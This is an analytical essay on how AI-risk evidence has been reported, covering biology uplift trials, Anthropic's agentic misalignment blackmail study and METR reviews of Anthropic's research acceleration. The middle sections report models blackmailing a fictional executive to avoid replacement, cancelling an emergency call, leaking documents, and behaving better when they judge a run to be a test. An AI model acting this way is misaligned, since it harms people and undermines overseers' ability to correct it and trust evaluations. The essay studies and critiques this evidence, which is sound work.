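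Another exploratory analysis compared how far people got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, according to the paper, or 16 of 17, according to Active Site's summary. Either count makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because people can reach a late step only after completing the earlier ones, so a group that does well at the start of a task will tend to stay ahead. The model for these steps treats each task separately and gives probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further. That is reasonable evidence of some benefit, though the analysis was unplanned.

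### How people have cited the trial

The paper's abstract reports the null result first, labels the 1.4 estimate as post-hoc and gives its interval. Active Site's public summary is less clear about this distinction in one place. Right after the completion rates of 5% and 7%, it gives a best estimate of "between 0.69x and 2.4x" for AI's effect. A reader would naturally take this range as the uncertainty around those two percentages, but it comes from the post-hoc model. The interval for the registered comparison is much wider and extends down to 0.24.

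The forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* put the null result in its title and called it the headline, which treats a failure to detect help as proof that there was none. By contrast, *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a University of Virginia essay, says that AI brought a roughly 1.4-fold improvement in "step-by-step advancement". The essay mentions the uncertainty but misidentifies the measure. The 1.4 figure refers to success at a whole task, and the steps were analysed separately.

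In METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a researcher who had worked on the trial wrote that it had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. This is reasonable if their earlier estimates assumed that many novices could do the work, because only 9 of 153 managed it. The result gives less support to the conclusion that AI adds little. The researcher warned that such trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other people may build better tools on top of the models, and advised policymakers not to rely on trials alone.

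Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. It's unclear how much participants would have gained from using the models more, though, because those who used them more did not do noticeably better at cell culture.

### Anthropic's planning trial

Nine months before this result appeared, Anthropic had placed stricter safeguards on its new model Claude Opus 4, partly because of its own tests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one test in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed scoring guide.

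TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that, according to Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan, people with Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than those with Google search or earlier models. "Significantly" can mean "much" in ordinary speech, so it is unclear from the phrase whether the difference passed a statistical test. With groups this small, a few unusually good or bad plans could change an average considerably.

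*Activating ASL3 protections* says that Anthropic strengthened its protections for Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model needed them. The company's policy requires stronger protections if a model reaches a set level of ability, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below that level. Anthropic later explained that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific education who tried to develop such weapons.

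This rule puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. If a trial is too small to be conclusive, Anthropic's policy leads to more safeguards, whereas OpenAI had summarised an inconclusive trial as showing "at most" a mild effect. Altman and Bland's advice about possible public hazards favours Anthropic's approach. A company that follows this approach will sometimes add safeguards that a model doesn't need, and must judge how far below the threshold is far enough.

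Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found no strong evidence in the companies' tests that AI can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but concluded that Anthropic was largely justified because the tests made the risk plausible. It suggested that answering the sceptics would probably require trials with physical work, such as the one Active Site then ran.

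### Plans and laboratory work

Someone could cite Anthropic's trial to show that AI helps novices a great deal and Active Site's to show that it doesn't help them. The trials had different participants and measured different things:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 biologists and 50 students | groups of 8 to 10 contractors | 153 people with little laboratory experience |
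| AI | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4 | several models, including Claude Opus 4 |
| Comparison | internet | internet | internet |
| Time | up to 5 hours | up to 2 days | 39 sessions of 4 hours |
| Outcome | scores for written answers | scores for a written plan | completed laboratory tasks |

A better model can't explain why Anthropic reported the larger effect, since Active Site's participants could also use Opus 4 and, in the last weeks, some newer models. A more likely explanation is that Anthropic scored written plans, while Active Site tested laboratory work. Language models are good at producing the detailed text that earns points in a written plan. In the laboratory, both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows manual skills better than text does. The models also often gave wrong information for the cloning task, and novices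 may have had trouble noticing the errors.

Another trial fits this explanation. *From Protocol to Pipette* reports that researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio gave novices difficult biology questions to answer on a computer, and that those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without.

A large effect on plans can also matter even if AI makes no difference in the laboratory. Suppose an attack requires both a sound plan and successful laboratory work. Without AI, 30% of people produce a sound plan; with it, 60% do. In either case, 6% succeed in the laboratory. If the two are independent, AI doubles the share who succeed at both, from 1.8% to 3.6%. Both trials could then be right about what they measured, but neither headline result would describe the combined risk.

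The 6% figure applies to novices who do the laboratory work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* proposes testing a setup in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment, and trained staff or an automated laboratory carries it out. The manual difficulties that stopped most of Active Site's participants would then matter much less.

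## How often AI models blackmail in tests

Behavioural tests show what a model does in a staged situation, whereas the biology trials tested people. The best-known result is that, in 96% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut it down. Journalists and politicians have cited this as a sign of what AI will do outside the laboratory, while an adviser to the US president has called the experiment irresponsible.

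### The scenario

Anthropic first reported the behaviour in May 2025 in the system card for Opus 4, the company's account of the model's tests and safeguards. In the test, Opus 4 worked for a fictional company whose emails implied that an engineer would soon replace it with another model and was having an affair. According to the system card, as quoted in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, the model's "only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement".

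A month later, Anthropic and several outside researchers published *Agentic Misalignment*, which ran a more detailed version of the test on 16 models from seven developers. According to the newsletter article *Good Models, Bad Choices*, the researchers told each model to promote American industrial competitiveness and gave it the ability to read and send company email. The emails revealed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace the model, and that he was having an affair. The model also learned that the other decision-makers were unavailable and that writing to them wouldn't change their minds.

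Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged whether each response was attempted blackmail, and a program checked the email addresses and looked for threatening words. A run counted as blackmail only if it passed both checks, which is a fairly strict definition. In one run that VentureBeat describes, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and told the executive's wife about the affair, which is harmful but isn't blackmail.

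In another scenario, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call to the emergency services. The researchers called this scenario "extremely contrived". Six models had these rates in the two scenarios, each based on 100 runs:

| Model | Blackmailed the executive | Cancelled the emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 65% |
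| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 94% |

Of these six models, DeepSeek-R1 blackmailed least often and let the executive die most often. A model's rate of harmful behavior in one scenario is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another, even when the same researchers designed both.

Some models had much lower rates. A TechCrunch article, *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail*, gives 12% for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, 9% for OpenAI's o3 and 1% for its o4-mini. The researchers had adapted the scenario for these models, so their rates aren't strictly comparable with the others. The study's opening chart omits these three models and shows five with rates of 79% or more. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gives DeepSeek-R1's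 79% as the lowest rate.

### What changed the rate

When the researchers removed both the threat to the model and the threat to its goal from the scenario, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. When the replacement would have had the same goal, some models still blackmailed the executive. Models also caused harm when there was a conflict over goals but no threat of replacement, and in a test involving a military contractor, all 16 leaked confidential documents at least occasionally.

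When the researchers told the models not to jeopardise human safety and not to use people's private affairs as leverage, blackmail fell from 96% to 37%. The instructions prevented more than half of the blackmail, although VentureBeat wrote in a subheading that they "failed to prevent" it. A company can't accept an assistant that breaks such a rule in 37% of runs, but the drop shows how much the headline figure depends on a few sentences in the prompt.

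In another version of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real or a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. Both rates are far below the 96% measured without this request, so the request probably reduced blackmail.

### What the 96% can support

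People have used the figure to make three different claims: that Opus 4 usually resorts to blackmail in this scenario, that AI models can resort to blackmail without being asked to, and that they are likely to do so in ordinary use.

The study supports the claim about the scenario well. Blackmail in 96 of 100 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 90% to 98%. The interval covers only chance variation between runs of the same scenario, and more runs wouldn't show what happens in a different one.

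The experiment also supports the claim that models can blackmail unprompted. The researchers gave the models material for blackmail but didn't tell them to use it. Many models from competing companies did, so a fault in one company's training is an unlikely explanation.

A forecast for ordinary use needs more information. The overall rate of blackmail would be

Σ (share of tasks that involve situation s) × (blackmail rate in situation s),

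summed over every situation a model might meet. The study estimated the second factor for a few situations and the first for none. If a model blackmails people 96% of the time in a situation that arises once in a million tasks, and never otherwise, its overall rate is about one in a million.

The researchers made no such forecast. They wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better alternatives. In a blog post named after the study, *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes their statements that current systems are "generally not eager to cause harm" and that they knew of no real cases. The researchers also warned that placing so many important facts side by side might have encouraged the models to use all of them.

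They concluded more broadly that the similar results across companies were a sign of "a more fundamental risk" from AI agents. This is plausible, but the companies all train their models on similar text, so the models may simply have responded alike to a familiar kind of story.

### Headlines and speeches

Some headlines had made broader claims than Anthropic even before the larger study appeared. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) presented the behaviour as one of Opus 4's abilities. In June, the page title of Harvey's *When AI Goes Rogue* (2025) claimed that, according to Anthropic, all AI models "will resort to blackmail if need be". The headline of Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* also said the chatbot would "let you die", which turns a test scenario about a fictional executive into a prediction about the reader.

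Nolan led with the 96% but quoted the researchers' explanation of the forced choice. A year later, also in Fortune, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *‘Maybe me too’* that "across 16 models, Claude threatened blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios". Only seven of the 16 models were versions of Claude. The 96% refers to repeated runs of one scenario, so writing "scenarios" makes the behaviour sound almost universal.

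Members of Britain's House of Lords have used the experiment to argue for restricting AI development. Lord Goldsmith described it in January 2026 as "a glimpse of what losing control looks like", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. He correctly called it an experiment but didn't mention that the researchers had removed the alternatives to blackmail. Hansard also records the Bishop of Hereford saying three weeks later that "early experimental examples of super AI" had threatened to blackmail their programmers. The models were ordinary commercial products, and the people they threatened were fictional. Neither speaker said how often the models resorted to blackmail, so both used the result mainly as proof that such behaviour is possible. That is the right use of the evidence, but without some idea of how likely the behaviour is, it gives little support to the bishop's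 call for an international moratorium.

In the Fox Business television segment *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Betsy Atkins, who chairs a Google Cloud advisory board, said that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", though in the blackmail scenario the researchers had given the models access to the email. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, replied that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get "this headline-grabbing result". He said that the model was following instructions and that, a year later, nobody had seen such behaviour in real use.

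Sacks is right that the researchers worked towards this outcome, so 96% can't be treated as a typical rate. But repeated revision doesn't make the result a fluke. If a model blackmailed people in only 1% of runs whatever the prompt, trying 200 prompts would never produce 96 cases in 100. The researchers also did their first experiments on Claude Sonnet 3.6, so the high rates for Google's and xAI's models are unlikely to come from tuning the scenario to them.

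His claim about instructions is weaker. Nobody told the models to blackmail anyone, and some blackmailed even after the researchers expressly forbade it. The lack of real cases is reassuring only if many AI agents have had the opportunity and the necessary access. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that permission barriers largely keep today's systems from taking such actions.

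### Lessons from talking apes

A more careful critique came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were excited when a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim. In his longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, Nim repeatedly begged for an orange. Terrace also found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

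Summerfield and colleagues think AI researchers also rely too much on striking anecdotes. The blackmail study did better than many, because it reported rates from 100 runs and released its code. The objection applies more to how others described it. In the server-room test, GPT-4.5 cancelled the emergency call in only 7% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 never did. VentureBeat and Live Science both illustrated the test with GPT-4.5's reasoning for letting the executive die, without mentioning the 7% rate.

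Another complaint is that studies often lack control conditions, which would show what a model does without the supposed cause of its misbehaviour. *Agentic Misalignment* included some. The researchers ran the blackmail scenario without the threats, and they dropped any model from the server-room results if it cancelled more than 1% of calls when the scenario gave it no motive to let the executive die. These controls show that the threats mattered, but not why. Summerfield and colleagues suggest using a harmless story with the same structure to test whether a model is protecting itself or just wavering between conflicting instructions. A model that is told to recommend one dessert and is then told that another is better may also waver, which wouldn't be evidence that it is dangerous.

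Conflicting instructions could explain much of the blackmail in the main scenario, and perhaps the 37% rate that remained after the researchers prohibited it. They are less convincing as an explanation when the replacement model had the same goal, since blackmail then did nothing to advance that goal. The model may still have been acting out a familiar story about a threatened machine.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to language that assumes intent, such as Anthropic's statement that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions". They compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't predict how he behaves offstage. The distinction affects the forecast because a model with a stable desire to survive might resort to blackmail in many situations, whereas a model that is playing a part may do so only when the situation resembles a story in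 which its character would. A victim would suffer the same harm in either case, because a model with email access can send a real threat while playing a part.

### Searching for rare behaviour

The usual defence of contrived tests is that rare behaviour is hard to find any other way. Suppose a model would blackmail someone in one of every 10,000 ordinary tasks. A tester who ran 100 ordinary tasks would have about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. Yet a service that handled a million tasks a day would produce about 100 cases daily. Testers therefore look for situations that make the behaviour more likely, which means they can't directly estimate how common it is in ordinary tasks.

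*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a forum post written when the study appeared, argues that such tests should establish whether a behaviour exists and what triggers it. The post overstates the study's consistency by claiming that every model had a rate above 80%, but it usefully proposes measuring how long people need to get a model to misbehave. Behaviour that appears after five minutes of ordinary use is more worrying than behaviour that takes a skilled team weeks to produce. The study's researchers could provide some of this information by publishing the blackmail rate for every version of the prompt they tried.

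Summerfield and colleagues accept that early warnings sometimes justify publishing before every control is in place. They reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because scheming could be catastrophic. A possible catastrophe is a good reason to take precautions on weak evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence stronger. They also think a model is much less dangerous if it can scheme but has no tendency to, since people can tell it how to behave. The 37% rate is a reason to be cautious about that claim, because the models sometimes used blackmail even when told not to.

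### When a model says it is in a test

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that it had fixed the behaviour in newer versions of Claude. It blamed internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to survive. The Next Web (2026) called this the simplest explanation, since the model had learned a pattern and the test matched it. The explanation also fits the comparison with an actor. According to Rogelberg, the company retrained Claude on stories about AI behaving admirably and taught it why some actions are better than others. The success of the retraining doesn't prove the explanation, because good examples could suppress a behaviour whatever had caused it.

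A low rate after such a fix is harder to interpret than the original 96%, because the model may simply be identifying more runs as tests. Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it treated as real and 6.5% of those it identified as tests. Suppose an older and a newer model both have these two rates, but the older one identifies half of its runs as tests and the newer one 95%. The overall blackmail rate would fall from about 31% to 9%, although the newer model would be no safer in the runs it treated as real. Such false reassurance is more likely for a well-known scenario with public code, which later models may have encountered in training.

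The split doesn't prove that recognising a test makes a model behave better, because the model itself sorted the runs into "real" and "test" instead of researchers assigning them at random. Reasoning that leads it to question the story may also lead it to consider the ethics. Summerfield and colleagues add that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer, and that distinguishing test transcripts from real ones doesn't show that a model knows it is being tested. Even if a model doesn't know, a low blackmail rate is misleading whenever text that looks like a test leads to better behaviour than text that doesn't.

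Researchers could check this by randomly varying how realistic the scenario is, and by testing scenarios that differ from the published one. New scenarios bring their own disputes about scoring. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (July 2026) reported on a simulation in which Claude overruled a fictional chief executive and helped an employee blow the whistle about a safety concern. The lead researcher saw serious gaps in control and accountability, but someone who thought the employee was right could count the same runs as good behaviour.

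## How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build their successors, and in 2026 it published several estimates of how much this speeds up its research. The estimates rest largely on data that only Anthropic has. METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning in May and again in November, when it also published its own estimate. The figures range from 1.1 to about 12, depending on what people compare.

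### Why a factor of two matters

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do, and one of its thresholds is "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In the August 2026 edition of its periodic risk report, Anthropic compared its own research speed-up with a factor of two. At that rate, a company makes two years' progress in one, so everyone else has half as long to notice a new danger and prepare for it.

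A company can truthfully report that it is below a threshold without showing how close it is. "Not yet a factor of 2" is true whether the estimate is 1.2 or 1.97, but 1.97 calls for much more urgent preparation.

### A missing answer counted as a no

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. In May, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this argument.

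METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing. Its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

Such a mistake can matter even if it barely changes the statistics. Suppose that 15 of 16 employees say a model can't replace a junior researcher, and the other leaves the question blank. If the blank counts as a no, the upper 95% limit on the share of similar employees who would say yes is about 17%. If the blank is excluded, the limit is 18%. But counting it as a no means reporting that all 16 employees said no, when only 15 answered.

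METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the research alone. An employee who works much faster with a model can still truthfully answer that it couldn't replace a colleague.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed.

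METR expected Anthropic to correct the public version and reviewed the planned changes separately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

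In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was significantly speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported this accurately. It also reported that Anthropic had become less confident in the assessment because its most concrete tests no longer captured all of its models' improvement.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa also reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less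 than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's later estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the 1.97 estimate was equally uncertain, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not enough to justify leaving the possibility out.

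METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

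If Brinsa's account is right, Anthropic's public sentence was accurate about the central estimate but left out the part of the uncertainty that mattered most for the threshold. That would fit the definition of spin, whatever the company's motive. The wording is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's approach to biological weapons risk a year earlier, when it strengthened its safeguards because it could not rule out that a model had reached the threshold for that risk.

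### Twice as fast as when?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, draws on much better access than the earlier reviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

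METR gave several figures for how the current rate of progress compares with the earlier rate:

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark index, Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

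The 95% interval describes the statistical uncertainty of one analysis. In the second row, the estimates range from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, depending on the choice of analysis. The last row is METR's opinion after seeing all the evidence, including evidence it could not publish. It isn't a confidence interval, although Zvi Mowshowitz labelled the 1.3 to 3 range as one in his newsletter, thezvi.

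The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's method estimates each model's ability C and each benchmark's difficulty D from the scores, using the S-shaped curve

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a sets how steeply scores rise with ability. "Twice as fast" means that C rises by about twice as many points a year. It doesn't mean that the models become twice as useful, or that Anthropic releases twice as many.

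The curve is nearly flat at the top, so small differences between high scores have a large effect on the estimate. A rise from 97% to 98% on a benchmark implies about ten times as much added ability as a rise from 50% to 51%. This makes recent progress harder to measure, because Anthropic's models score near the maximum on more and more of the benchmarks.

The estimated acceleration depends just as much on the baseline. METR's overall judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 1.9 times. If the early scores missed some progress and the true earlier rate was 13 points a year, the acceleration would be only about 1.5 times, with no change in the recent models.

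This may be one reason the figure is lower, at 1.4, when all developers are included. METR offers two explanations: earlier scores may have understated Anthropic's progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first would mean that 1.9 is too high, and the second that Anthropic's scores may be a better guide to real progress than its rivals' scores. The public figures don't show which explanation is right.

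The choice of models also affected the result. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because METR included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these, which finished training between July and October.

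Mowshowitz writes that with only public models, someone could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. METR had good reason to include them, since a company's current pace appears first in its unreleased models. But outsiders can't test those models, so they can't check the part of the data that distinguishes a lasting acceleration from a single jump.

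METR's list of possible errors, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted in German, includes reasons the index could overstate progress and reasons it could understate it. The index focuses on tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on messier work may be slower. But growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in the models' practical effects.

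METR had not expected a marked acceleration, because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. Its team still disagreed after seeing the data, but most came to believe the pace had roughly doubled. Their earlier doubts make it less likely that confirmation bias explains this conclusion.

### How much of the gain comes from AI

Measuring the acceleration requires the rates of progress before and after October 2025. Working out how much of the acceleration comes from AI also requires the rate Anthropic would have achieved over the same period without AI, which nobody can observe. A randomised trial estimates such a rate from a control group, but there is no control group for Anthropic as a whole.

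METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. The remaining possible causes include AI help, extra staff, better data and new training methods. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share for the whole year may be lower than it is now.

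Even if both of METR's main figures are right, AI may not have doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. Suppose progress was 1 unit a year before October 2025 and is 1.9 now, with AI responsible for 80% of the increase. Without that contribution, the rate would be 1.18, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18). If AI were responsible for only 55% of the increase, it would make progress about 1.35 times as fast. Both estimates are somewhat too low if AI was already helping in the baseline period.

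This distinction affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. According to Benzinga, the August statement compared research with AI to research without it, whereas METR's 1.9 compares one period with another. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read the November assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her reading is reasonable if the threshold covers the overall pace of progress, but if it covers only AI's contribution, METR's published figures aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed it.

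People at Anthropic told METR that the gains come mainly from researchers using AI as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR also saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

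### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express reports that users of the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice the figure employees had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae described the same estimates as "up to" 12 times faster, although 12 was the average and the employees were estimating productivity rather than speed.

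METR considered the estimates very weak evidence. They came partly from informal Slack polls, which people answered with little effort. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial had also misjudged whether AI made them faster.

Even accurate answers would not measure the speed of the whole company. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half goes to waiting for training runs that AI doesn't shorten. The project then takes 1/2 + 1/24, or about 54%, of its former time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals is therefore compatible in principle with METR's estimate, as are much smaller gains if there is less waiting.

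Earlier figures had already met with disbelief. In *wunan's shortform*, the forum user wunan pointed to an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median gain of 2x and a mean gain of more than 3x. A few very high answers can pull up an average in this way, so an average of 12x may be well above what a typical employee reported.

For Mythos, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff productivity and called it "consistent with our own internal experience". Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, argued in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having employees who did four hours' work in every hour, meetings included, without any AI. It thought a gain of that kind very unlikely.

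Records of merged code don't rely on self-assessment, but they measure the amount of code rather than productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) nevertheless argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. He notes that others at METR disagree.

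Kwa's argument assumes that each line of code is as useful as before and that the same function doesn't take more lines. In a simple economic model where coding accounts for a third of research output, eight times as much code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. If AI needs twice as many lines for the same function, useful code has grown only fourfold, and output rises by about 59%. Nobody has measured this difference in coding style, and it could determine whether the result is above or below two.

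### How the press reported the doubling

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) opens with the claim that Anthropic is developing AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's narrower claim covered only capabilities on well-specified tasks and used a baseline of about a year and a half. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, by the journalists Chan and Huamani, included the restriction to well-specified tasks and the possibility that Anthropic had understated its earlier progress.

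These reports contrasted the doubling with the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the industry to slow down. But he made that call on 12 September 2026, after most of the progress METR measured. The result therefore shows that the company had been speeding up before his call, but provides little evidence of what it did afterwards.

Some commentary treated METR's assessment as stronger support than it was. In his introduction to the German reprint, the editor Patrick Wood noted that METR used the word "acceleration" 153 times, then lowered his own estimate of the doubling time for AI's abilities from 3.1 to 3.0 months. How often a report on acceleration uses the word is not evidence of how fast the acceleration is.

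### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted information. Bot Mutiny says the material METR saw but could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

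Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended them in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

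This reason is plausible for training methods and algorithms. It is weaker for summary figures, because knowing how fast Anthropic is progressing does little to help a rival copy it. KSL reports that the redactions also limited how METR could present more detailed estimates of acceleration.

Redaction can skew the public evidence even if the company removes material only because it is secret, regardless of the result, which would not be selective reporting in the strict sense. The methods that contributed most to the acceleration are probably also the ones Anthropic most wants to protect, in which case the public sees the weaker evidence for acceleration. The redacted material might also contain reasons for doubt, such as signs of an approaching bottleneck.

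Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case for acceleration than it was allowed to publish. METR's own description only partly supports this, because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should for a question this important.

Besides the redactions, the report lacks information that Anthropic withheld from METR itself in a few cases. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion on this, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, but the company presumably knew the split and could have anticipated what METR would find.

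METR disclosed possible pressures on its own judgement too. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies if it criticised redactions.

A right to redact doesn't always lead to missing evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed to terms that let Anthropic block their whole review, but Anthropic removed nothing. They made only minor changes after its comments, none of which altered a conclusion. However, they relied only on the internal version of the risk report, so they had far less sensitive material to disclose.

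Brinsa complained that the public had been given the conclusion without the evidence. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for the access, and he urged Congress to subpoena the full report. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. Readers will be able to judge how close the company is to a factor of two if that analysis gives a central estimate with its uncertainty and states whether the threshold counts all acceleration or only AI's share.

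## Government estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones

In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind the best American ones. Other estimates of much the same gap range from two months to seven. A government institute can test downloadable models without anyone's permission, whereas METR could measure the pace of research at Anthropic only with data the company agreed to share. The institute also has no AI product to sell. But it chooses the tasks, the comparison models and the wording, and the politicians above it may prefer one answer.

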